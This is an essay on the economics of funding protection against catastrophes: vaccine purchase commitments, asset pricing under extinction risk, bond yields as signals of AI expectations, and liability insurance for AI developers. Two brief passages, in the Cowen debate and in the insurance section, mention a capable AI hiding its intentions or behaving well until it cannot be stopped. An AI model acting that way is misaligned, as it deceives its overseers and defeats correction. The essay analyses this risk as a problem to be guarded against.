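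Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. The FDA, part of his department, has since reached a different conclusion about flu. Alvarado reported in June that the agency's advisers had backed a Moderna vaccine it had declined to review earlier in the year (*Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*, 2026). The FDA later approved the first mRNA flu vaccine (CIDRAP, *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*).

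Moderna found another funder for its bird flu vaccine after losing its American funding. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI, 2025) agreed in December to contribute up to $54.3 million to a phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for a licence. In return, Moderna would reserve 20% of its production capacity in a pandemic to supply poorer countries at affordable prices. The trial is now under way in Britain and the United States with around 4,000 adults, according to Gavi's *How a rapid-response bird flu vaccine trial is shaping global preparedness*.

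CEPI's contribution is about 7% of the $766 million, and it does not include an order for a stockpile. Moderna also had an advantage over VaxGen because it was developing a seasonal flu vaccine with the same technology, and it can use that vaccine's trial data when it applies for a licence for the pandemic one. A start-up with only a pandemic vaccine might not have survived until December.

For an investor, it hardly matters whether the officials who cancelled these awards were right. If they sincerely believed that the vaccines did not work, they had a duty to stop paying, just as their predecessors, who believed the opposite, had good reason to sign. American government contracts generally allow the government to cancel for its own convenience, paying for the work done so far but not the profit the company expected from the rest. Anyone financing a company for ten years therefore has to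 consider what several future administrations will believe.

### How an advance market commitment works

An advance market commitment is meant to make the promise much harder to withdraw. Sponsors specify what a product must do and who will judge it, then legally commit to spend a fixed sum on it, at a price high enough to repay both development and production. Companies fund the research themselves. Once the judges approve a product, the sponsors add to the price whenever a country orders it. If every company fails, or no country wants the product, the sponsors keep their money. A successful company must also agree to keep selling at a low price after the sponsors' money runs out.

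The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the World Bank guaranteed the payments, so companies did not have to rely on every donor keeping its word. Companies had to supply poor countries for at most $3.50 a dose in the long run. The fund added another $3.50 a dose for early supplies, enough to cover about 430 million doses. Each company's share of the fund depended on how much it committed to supply. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, 15% of the 200 million target, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

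In 2020, Kremer, Snyder and the economist Jonathan Levin credited the programme's three vaccines with immunising more than 150 million children and saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Those totals don't show what the commitment itself added, because donors would probably have bought some pneumococcal vaccine without it. The three economists also compared pneumococcal vaccines with rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment, and found that pneumococcal vaccination in poor countries caught up with the worldwide rate about five years faster. This suggests that the commitment helped, but the vaccines differed in other ways, and Kremer had helped to develop the idea of advance market commitments.

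Critics objected that the commitment had not caused companies to invent the early vaccines. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and the versions from GSK and Pfizer were already far advanced by 2007. The money probably did more to get factories built and prices settled. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, also thought the prices were too high. In 2015 it called for $5 per child for all three doses, when the maximum long-run price was $10.50. The Serum Institute of India later offered a vaccine at $2 a dose, or $6 for three. The earlier price may not have been excessive, since the Indian vaccine came a decade later and donors had helped to pay for its development. But the difference shows how hard it is for sponsors to set a price in advance. If they offer too little, no company starts work, and if they offer too much, they buy fewer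 doses than they could have.

### Advance purchases of COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020 many companies already had candidate vaccines, and governments needed those companies to build factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) argues that a promise to buy vaccines is an expensive way to get the factories built. It recommends that governments pay most of the cost of the factories directly. Economists call such payments "push" funding and payment for a successful product "pull" funding.

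Suppose two companies can each build a factory for $100 million. One has an 80% chance of success and the other 20%. To break even on average, the stronger company needs $125 million if it succeeds, but the weaker one needs $500 million. If a government wants both factories and can't tell the companies apart, it has to offer each $500 million for success. It can then expect to pay $500 million in total, whereas paying for both factories directly would cost $200 million.

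Pull funding works better for long research projects because sponsors can't easily check what research should cost, and companies with poor prospects have a reason to stay away if they are spending their own money. Some still take part, as VaxGen did when it accepted BioShield's terms at odds of 10% to 15%. For factories, Ahuja and her co-authors suggest paying slightly less than the full cost, to deter companies with no realistic chance, and adding a reward for speed.

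Governments used both push and pull funding for COVID-19 vaccines. Many contracts paid for late-stage trials and larger factories in exchange for a set number of doses. Pfizer's contract had only pull funding, which paid for doses on delivery. The company built capacity at its own risk before approval, but not enough to supply the world in 2021. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent $18 billion on six vaccine candidates.

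Ahuja and her co-authors estimated in February 2021 that building capacity early would let the United States finish vaccinating in July instead of October, a benefit of about $390 billion. They estimated that backing 27 candidates, for more than three times the money, would have brought the date forward to March and added $167 billion. In these forecasts, they assumed that supply would set the pace, not people's willingness to be vaccinated. They also acknowledged that they may have underestimated how many candidates would work, in which case backing fewer would have been enough.

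Advance purchases also affected who got vaccines first. By June 2022 only 13% of people in low-income countries had completed a first course, according to Athey and colleagues. Some countries had signed contracts expecting early doses but ended up behind others in the queue for the same factory. Rich countries' orders harmed poorer ones if the number of factories was fixed, because each early order took another buyer's place, but if production could grow, the orders paid for factories that later served everyone. Companies had more capacity at the end of 2020 than forecasters had expected, which suggests that production could grow at least somewhat.

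### Which existential risks a commitment could cover

An advance purchase commitment needs a product that sponsors can describe and test before the disaster. Protective equipment easily meets this condition. For example, a government could promise to buy a cheap reusable mask that lasts 20 years in storage. It should pay when the masks reach the warehouse, because a company that gets paid only when people use them would still depend on a pandemic for its revenue.

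Vaccines against known pathogens are harder but feasible. Researchers can't deliberately expose volunteers to anthrax, for instance, so the FDA accepts evidence from animal studies. Nobody can specify a vaccine for an engineered virus that does not exist yet, but sponsors could pay for the ability to respond to one. They might give a company the genetic sequence of an unfamiliar but harmless microbe and check how soon the company produces a million doses of a candidate vaccine.

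A sponsor could also easily verify the results of asteroid searches, and could pay for each newly catalogued object above a certain size. But NASA knows how to build a suitable telescope and has ordered one, so a prize for results might add little.

A purchase commitment could cover some tools for AI safety, such as monitoring software. It could not cover "safe AI" as a whole, because no known test can show that a highly capable model will behave well in every situation. A developer could also design a product to pass the sponsors' test without making it safe. Preventing nuclear war depends mostly on agreements between governments, which no company can supply.

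Even where a suitable product exists, companies have to believe that the government will buy it. BioShield began with ten years of authorised funding but now depends on annual budgets, and received $850 million for 2026. Most current proposals would enlarge those budgets. The Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group, wants $1 billion for BioShield and $1.4 billion for BARDA in 2027. The GHTC wants Congress to create a dedicated budget for BARDA's work on influenza and emerging diseases, which BARDA and its partners say needs $775 million. CEPI is using push funding, and in June 2026 it offered POP Biotechnologies up to $9.7 million for a vaccine platform that might be adapted to Disease X, according to CIDRAP's *Quick takes*.

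All of these would help companies pay for research or win their next contract, but none would oblige a future government to buy the finished product. The pneumococcal sponsors dealt with that problem by having the World Bank guarantee the money. In an American equivalent, Congress would probably need to put enough money for several years of purchases into a fund that later administrations could not cancel, and legislators may be reluctant to tie up billions of dollars for a product that might never exist.

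## Why investments cannot pay out after extinction

Nobody can make money from correctly predicting human extinction. An investor who foresees a recession can bet against the companies it will hurt. But a contract that pays $1,000 if humanity dies out by 2050 is worth nothing today, however likely extinction is, because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

A company that helps prevent extinction keeps its investors alive to enjoy the result, but it also preserves the value of everyone else's assets, such as bakeries, banks and houses. Its shareholders get no more of this benefit than people who never invested in it, so the public-good problem that applies to safety also applies to wealth.

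### Why frightened investors have no reason to favour prevention

Economists have a standard formula for what an asset is worth, and Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, add the possibility of extinction to it. If an asset makes a single payment Y in h years' time, its price today is

price = E[ β^h × (u′(C_later) / u′(C_now)) × S × Y ]

E is an expected value and β reflects ordinary impatience. The fraction compares how much an extra dollar will matter to people when the payment is due with how much it matters now. S is 1 if humanity still exists at that time and 0 if not.

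The fraction explains why people buy insurance. A fire policy pays out when its owner has just lost a house and badly needs money, so the policy can be worth more than its average payout. Extinction is a far worse loss than a fire, but S is 0 afterwards, so no payment made then has any value.

The probability of survival, S, also affects all assets in the same way. If humanity has a 5% chance of dying out before 2050, the price of any payment due in 2050 is 5% lower, other things being equal, whether it comes from a vaccine company or a biscuit factory. An investor who becomes more afraid of extinction therefore has a reason to own less of everything, but not to move money from the biscuit factory to the vaccine company.

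Investors who own a slice of the whole market can benefit from preventing extinction and still lose money by paying for it alone. Suppose the world's shares are worth $100 trillion, a pension fund owns 0.5% of them, and a $10 billion project would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If share prices fully reflect the risk, the project raises the total value of shares by about $100 billion. The fund gains $500 million of that, so it would lose $9.5 billion by paying for the whole project. A group of funds that together owned 10% of the market could break even, but each would do better if the others paid.

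Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that share prices reflect the risk of extinction. If investors have never thought about extinction, reducing the risk won't raise share prices. The fund's savers would still be safer, and most of them presumably value their lives more than their pensions, but the fund's accounts don't include that added safety.

### The "Paradox of Doom"

Some kinds of prevention take decades to produce a benefit, which would be lost if extinction happened first. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who recognise a high risk of extinction become more impatient and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it.

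In one model, each year a person has a chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a chance M of dying out. A person who cares only about their own consumption multiplies the value of a future benefit by (1 − M)(1 − m) for each year of waiting. The two risks have the same effect because either event would end that person's consumption.

Now suppose people care about their descendants as much as themselves, and the birth rate is b. The yearly factor becomes

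(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and only 1 − M is left. Someone who plants an oak may die before it is fully grown, but their children will have the timber unless humanity dies out. The factor 1 − M also remains in full in Growiec and Prettner's "selfish gene" version, in which children only partly make up for a death because each carries about half of a parent's genes.

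The table shows how much of its value a benefit keeps if it arrives in 50 years. The values for the selfish person are based on an assumed 1% yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes.

| Who is deciding | Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | Extinction risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who cares only about themselves | 58% | 37% |
| Someone who cares equally about descendants, with a constant population | 95% | 61% |

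Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent extinction, and they recommend binding international agreements to counteract this. But M is a constant in their model, so no amount of spending can change it. The model therefore shows how people would value an oak or a dam in a more dangerous world, not how they would value making the world less dangerous.

Growiec and Prettner make one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk. This exception is very large, because hardly anyone would pay for prevention they didn't believe would work.

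If population and consumption are constant, a measure that halves this year's extinction risk and does nothing afterwards is worth half a year of consumption, whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 1%. As in David Thorstad's model, the higher risk does not change the measure's value.

The paradox reverses once people are also impatient for other reasons. Growiec and Prettner leave those reasons out for simplicity, but they note that macroeconomic models typically use a discount rate of around 5% a year. At that rate, the future is worth about 20 years of consumption in the safer world and 17 in the more dangerous one. Halving this year's risk is then worth about four days of consumption in the safer world and a month in the more dangerous one. Even if the measure took 50 years to work, it would be worth about five times as much in the more dangerous world.

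Growiec and Prettner's conclusion does hold for a measure that removes a fixed amount of risk, as in Thorstad's model. In their original model, removing 0.05 percentage points of risk is worth half a year of consumption in the safer world and only 18 days in the more dangerous one. With the 5% discount, the difference almost disappears, because the same reduction is worth 3.6 days in the safer world and 3.1 days in the more dangerous one.

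Their argument also has trouble explaining why people neglect prevention now. People become impatient because of the risk they perceive, not the true risk, and Growiec and Prettner think political decision-makers behave as if M were close to zero. Someone who ignores the danger can't have become impatient because of it. The paradox is better read as a warning that frightening people about extinction may not make them invest unless they also hear about something that would help.

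Venture investors typically require a payoff of about 15 times their money after ten years. Allowing for a 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise that to only about 16.5 times.

### What interest rates might reveal

If many investors did expect extinction, interest rates might be higher. In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people who expect to die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will die out next year. A lender who wants to break even on average would have to charge 100% interest, because the loan has only a 50% chance of being repaid.

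Some evidence suggests that individuals invest less in their future when they expect to die sooner. Chow and his co-authors cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. Another study found that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which greatly shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few papers found that Americans who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, though Chow and his co-authors consider that evidence weak.

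Expecting to be rich has a similar effect, as a formula called the Ramsey rule shows:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (after inflation), ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance of death, g is the growth rate, and σ measures how much people dislike changes in their consumption over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, then growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% gives 31%, because people who expect to be 30% richer every year will lend today only at a high interest rate.

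Chow and his co-authors applied this to "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They assumed a 15% chance that its arrival would kill everyone and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year. Without it, their model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. The rate rises as its arrival becomes more likely:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
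|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |

The actual 30-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and his co-authors concluded that investors either did not expect transformative AI soon or were badly mistaken. If they were mistaken, traders could make roughly $1 trillion by betting against American government bonds, which lose value when rates rise.

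Real rates have since risen a good deal. The real rate on ten-year American bonds rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.95% in early December, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). In August, the Treasury sold 30-year bonds at a real rate of 2.973%, the highest at such a sale in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

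The model would predict the rise of about 1.4 percentage points if investors had gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it somewhat more than a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. But the rate itself, just under 3%, is close to the 2.8% the model gives with no transformative AI. Chow and his co-authors trust changes in the rate more than its level, because their simple model was already predicting too high a rate in 2022.

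The rise in bond yields also has more ordinary explanations. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, connects it to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026). The main evidence is that long-term rates hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. Rates should have dropped if AI companies' borrowing had been holding them up. In three models covered in EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), expectations about future short-term rates account for much of the increase. That does not rule out AI as a cause, since investors who expected rapid growth would also expect high short-term rates later.

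### Why the signal is hard to read

Even if AI did cause the rise, interest rates would not show whether investors expect it to kill them or make them rich. In Chow and his co-authors' model, increasing the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from zero to 100% raises the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that the extremes, which they call "doom" and "bliss", affect prices in exactly the same way, because money is useless both to the dead and to people who already have everything they could want.

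Share prices do not reliably show whether investors fear extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that faster growth from AI would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today. Fear of extinction would also lower share prices, so the overall effect of transformative AI on them could be positive or negative.

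Andrews and Farboodi tracked interest rates on American government bonds around 15 major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction, rates should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In a simple version of their model, that corresponds to a fall of about 0.13 percentage points in the yearly chance of doom or bliss, or to lower expected growth. The sample is small, other news arrived in the same weeks, and the results predate most of the recent progress in AI. Still, they count against the idea that investors were growing steadily more afraid of extinction in those two years.

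Economists disagree about whether transformative AI would raise interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that expecting it could raise rates well before any breakthrough. A year later, Maresca published a different model in which rates can fall instead. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate in that model falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. One possible reason is that people who expect machines to take their jobs want to save more.

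People who expect a disaster that they will probably survive, such as a severe pandemic, may save more to get through it, which lowers interest rates. Fear of extinction can raise rates, so the two effects can partly cancel out, and low rates are therefore weak evidence that investors think humanity is safe.

High interest rates would make it harder for a company that sells prevention to raise money, just as investors came to believe in the danger. If the company expects to earn $1 million 30 years from now, that revenue is worth about $440,000 today at a real rate of 2.8%, but only about $180,000 at 5.9%, the rate in the model with a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

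### Getting paid before the end

Someone who expects extinction can still profit by getting the money before it happens. Chow and his co-authors suggest that donors who think the market underestimates the danger should borrow now and spend the money on work such as AI safety. If a donor borrows $10 at no interest and there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, the expected repayment is $5.

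The advantage is much smaller at lower risks. Suppose a donor borrows $1 million for 30 years at a real rate of 3%. The donor will owe about $2.4 million if humanity survives. With a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the expected repayment is $1.8 million, about a quarter less. That may persuade a donor who already wants to give, but humanity would probably survive, and someone would then have to repay the full $2.4 million, which a company with no customers could not do.

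The economist Tyler Cowen argued in October 2024, in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, that someone who bet against the market could collect well before a catastrophe wiped everyone out, because prices should start to fall as signs of trouble appear. Many people who fear such a disaster had told him that there is no way to "short the apocalypse", meaning to profit from it by betting that prices will fall.

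In August 2026, Cowen suggested in *Mistakes in financial economics*, on Marginal Revolution, keeping most of one's money in shares and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only after a very large fall. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price until a fixed date. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a one-year option to sell it at 50 costs 0.2. In nearly every year the option expires worthless, but if the index falls to 20, the owner receives 30, or 150 times the option's price.

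The writer Tom Chivers had objected that betting against shares made no sense for someone with his views. He expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make the bet lose money. He also sees a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, which would make winning pointless. Cowen's plan deals with the first problem, because the investor still owns shares and would lose only the cost of the options in a boom. The second problem depends on whether there would be a period of visible danger between the boom and extinction.

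Cowen thinks many, and perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios include such a period. Some people he debated thought the end would come as a complete surprise, because a highly capable AI would hide its intentions. Cowen answered that they were predicting that neither events nor their own arguments would ever persuade any more investors, which would be odd if the arguments were good.

That answer leaves out the possibility that investors could become more worried while AI companies' profits grew even faster. Share prices might then keep rising until extinction. Chow and his co-authors accept that a sudden catastrophe would also defeat a bet on interest rates, but they think this requires both an extremely fast advance in AI and a low opinion of markets.

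Timing is a problem even if the warning comes. At the prices in the example, someone who spent $5,000 a year for 15 years before the index fell to 20 would have paid $75,000 and would collect $750,000. If the options had cost ten times as much, they would only have broken even. The options would pay nothing if the index declined slowly, without ever falling by half within a year.

The winnings could still be useful. Cowen suggests that a successful investor could use them to relieve suffering in Somalia for the few years that remained. If the crash came early enough, the investor could spend the money on preventing the disaster. This should especially interest AI safety donors, because much of their wealth is in AI shares and would shrink in the same crash.

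Cowen suspects that worried people don't buy the options because they don't really believe their own predictions. That may be true of some, but people can also fail to prepare for things they do expect. For example, many people who expect to grow old don't save for a pension.

Whoever is right about the options, buying them would do little to fund prevention. Their owner profits if markets panic, whether or not anyone then averts the disaster, and gets nothing if prevention works so well that markets never panic. Someone who fears a pandemic might do better to buy shares in a company that makes protective equipment, since orders would surge at the first sign of an outbreak and their money would already have paid for masks. But this works only for disasters that give some warning.

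### AI shares as insurance against AI

People who worry about AI may have a reason to invest in the companies that build it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares to protect themselves against losing their incomes to AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, designed the model, and AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen writes in the preface that one result, about households that would try to block AI development, is wrong as written. The results about share prices do not depend on it.

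In the model, a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI, has a small chance of happening each year. It raises total consumption by half but halves a typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while those from other companies rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs money, as fire insurance does. The household cannot insure itself completely, because founders and early investors hold much of the AI industry privately.

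Investors in the model pay extra for this protection. If a singularity has a 1% chance of occurring each year and never causes extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. Chen notes that technology shares have become expensive compared with the rest of the market. That is weak evidence for the theory, because investors who were merely optimistic about AI profits would also have bid up those shares.

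Chen models prices rather than how much companies invest, but higher share prices make it easier to fund investment. If an AI company's shares double in price, it can raise the same money by selling half as many. To the extent that people buy AI shares because they fear for their jobs, their demand makes it cheaper to build the technology they fear. A company that prevents extinction attracts no similar demand, because its success does not produce a large payment when its shareholders are short of money.

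The risk of extinction makes AI shares less attractive as insurance, since they pay nothing if everyone is dead, but the effect is surprisingly small. When Chen assumes a 20% chance that a singularity kills everyone, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends. Per dollar of dividends, they still cost 1.7 times as much as other shares.

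## Why those who create the risks buy little protection

Companies and laboratories that could cause a catastrophe buy some protection against it, but far less than society would want, even though they know the dangers better than the public does and some of them have a great deal of money. One reason is that they would never have to pay for most of the damage.

### Damage larger than the company

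Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm in the coming year. (COVID-19 may have cost the United States even more than that.) Society's expected loss is $10 billion. But a court can take only what the company owns, so the company's own expected loss is at most

p × min(A, H) = 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

Here p is the probability of the disaster, A is the company's assets and H is the harm. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and halves the risk. Society would gain $5 billion from it, a hundred times the cost. The company would gain at most $5 million, so it has no financial reason to pay for it.

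Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell. Trout (2025) describes a complication in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. A company facing bankruptcy gets its precautions at a discount, because victims can't collect money it has already spent on safety. Shavell pointed out that this matters little for unlikely disasters. At odds of 1 in 1,000, the discount is a tenth of a cent per dollar. Trout also cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in practice.

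Richer companies have more to lose. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, according to Mowshowitz. With the same 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, its expected cash loss would be $131 million. A company whose shares were worth $3 trillion could have an expected loss of up to $3 billion, so it would pay $50 million to halve the risk.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many start-ups could not. Trout had previously argued that the judgment-proof problem is the main reason the largest developers take too little care, but now concluded that it is not.

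However, Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company, and AI could do far more harm than that. Extinction would make every company judgment-proof. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 330 million Americans alone would be a loss of $3,300 trillion, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction has an expected cost of at least $3.3 trillion. Even the $3 trillion company could cover less than 0.1% of the full loss, and no court would exist to make it pay. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent extinction only if the same precautions also prevent smaller disasters.

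Laboratories that work with dangerous viruses have another reason not to fear lawsuits, since victims must show who caused the harm. Investigators still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A laboratory that accidentally started a pandemic might therefore pay no damages, even if it had the money.

### How insurance can make a company more careful

Liability insurance pays the people a company harms, which can make the company less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. But an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to prevent them. It can charge careless customers more, inspect their premises and refuse to cover those who skip basic precautions. Insurers also fund safety research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity.

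Suppose the law makes the $10 billion company buy $20 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, which is $20 million a year. Together with the expected loss of its own assets, the risk now costs the company $30 million a year instead of $10 million. Halving the risk would save it $15 million a year if the insurer can see the improvement and lowers the premium. The company would therefore buy a precaution that cost $12 million, but still not the one that costs $50 million.

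If the worst possible accident did $30 billion of harm, the insurance and the company's assets would cover all of it, and the company would have the right incentive. If the harm were $10 trillion, the company would still face only 0.3% of the cost. The law has to require the insurance because the company would not choose to pay $20 million a year for cover that mostly protects other people.

Whether insurance makes companies safer on balance depends on the circumstances. Trout finds that it has the most potential to do so where accidents are rare, very large and harm people who are not customers. It also helps if the insurer specialises in one industry, has a few large customers and stands to lose a lot of money. The law should make a company pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. If only careless companies pay, courts tend to judge them by what the rest of the industry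 does, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping its standards low.

Insurers have sometimes helped customers avoid blame without making anyone safer, for example by hiring lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. The evidence on pollution is mixed, roughly as Trout would predict. Insurance seems to reduce catastrophic oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes makes small, frequent pollution worse.

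### Losses too large to insure

Ordinary insurance works because most customers have no accident in a given year. If 30,000 households each have a 1-in-300 chance of a fire, about 100 will have one, and the premiums from all 30,000 can pay for the damage. A disaster that strikes every customer at once leaves nobody to pay for the others. Insurers also have no record of losses from which to calculate a premium for a disaster that has never happened.

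Insurers also have limited capital. Trout reports that American property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion available to absorb losses in 2023. A $10 trillion disaster would cost about nine times that amount.

Governments can make those who create risks buy more protection, as the United States did with nuclear power. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers did not offer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance, limited their liability and committed the government to help with larger losses. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects plants and charges more to insure those that do badly. Since 1975, operators have also had to share the cost of a major accident at any plant.

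The nuclear insurers seem to have judged the risk fairly well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later accident records supported the insurers' estimate. The insurers may have benefited from hindsight, because the study appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

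That accident happened at an insured plant, so insurance did not guarantee safety. After inflation, the pool has hardly raised its maximum cover since 1957. Victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the legal limit on liability, so the Act in effect makes nuclear operators judgment-proof for the worst accidents.

Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. In 2002 Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover and committed the government to share very large losses.

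Trout concludes that insurers can price only the dangers they have thought about. In the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, life insurers coped fairly well because they already modelled epidemics, while insurers that covered business interruptions took heavy losses because they had not expected long lockdowns. Insurers have now thought about AI catastrophes, but that does not give them the capital to cover one.

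### What insurers exclude and offer

Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurance policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over who pays. Insurers have begun to resolve this uncertainty by excluding AI. Jergler (2026) found them preparing exclusions in July in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes.

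One reason for caution is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, as Trout and colleagues point out. A flaw in one model could therefore bring claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week.

Start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo sell specialist AI insurance, as do established insurers such as Munich Re. But in late 2025 Trout found that these products covered only small and medium accidents involving customers. Ordinary policies almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the economy was largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

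In an October 2026 filing, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that its current policies might be insufficient, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Insurance had not fully paid for even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement equaled about 1% of the money Anthropic had on hand.

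### Proposals to make developers buy cover

Trout wants a law requiring only the few most advanced AI developers to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover and could not buy it from an insurer it owned, since that would bring no outside scrutiny. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that sum. Trout expects that none would voluntarily offer cover much above $500 million.

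The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers failed to agree, the government would make insurance companies form a pool, as insurers did for nuclear power, and developers would probably pay more. Trout prefers a mutual because each developer would save money when the others had fewer accidents. That would give developers a reason to inspect one another and to jointly fund safety research that rivals could otherwise copy without paying.

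Insurance cover of $2 billion would do little by itself to correct the incentives in the $10 trillion example, because at odds of 1 in 1,000 the expected payout is only $2 million a year. But nervous insurers might charge much more. At 6% of the cover, the premium would be $120 million, and a developer could save a lot by convincing the insurer that its models were safe.

That requires an insurer that can tell which developers are safer. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can, given their record with cyberattacks. Trout agrees that this would be difficult but suggests that a mutual could borrow engineers from its members. Premiums could also depend on something easier to measure, such as how widely a company's models are used, which would at least discourage reckless expansion.

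Trout acknowledges that no commercial insurer could cover extinction, but expects precautions against lesser catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction too, to the extent that the two risks are related. This seems reasonable for some dangers. Better security against model theft, for instance, could prevent both a costly cyberattack and an engineered pandemic. The argument is less convincing for an AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, because an insurer would have no earlier accidents to learn from.

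Law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that insurance pay only after a developer's own assets run out, so the developer would still risk losing all of them. For the most extreme risks, Trout and colleagues suggest government backing and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

A government could also charge developers a premium for disasters too large for any insurer, an idea that Trout compares to a tax. This solves the problem that nobody can sue after extinction, because the government collects the money beforehand and can spend it on safety. But the right amount depends on a probability that nobody can measure. A premium based only on American lives would be $3.3 trillion a year for a developer with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing extinction, which amounts to a ban. If the chance were one in a million, the premium would be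 $3.3 billion a year, which the largest developers could afford.

### The cost of falling behind

Trout thinks competition distorts the largest developers' decisions more than the limit on what they can lose does, and doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

Anthropic told investors that postponing or withholding a model for safety reasons could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so a delay that sent 2% of one quarter's sales to a rival would lose it $336 million. An unprecedented disaster, by contrast, may never happen, or may happen after the managers who took the risk have left.

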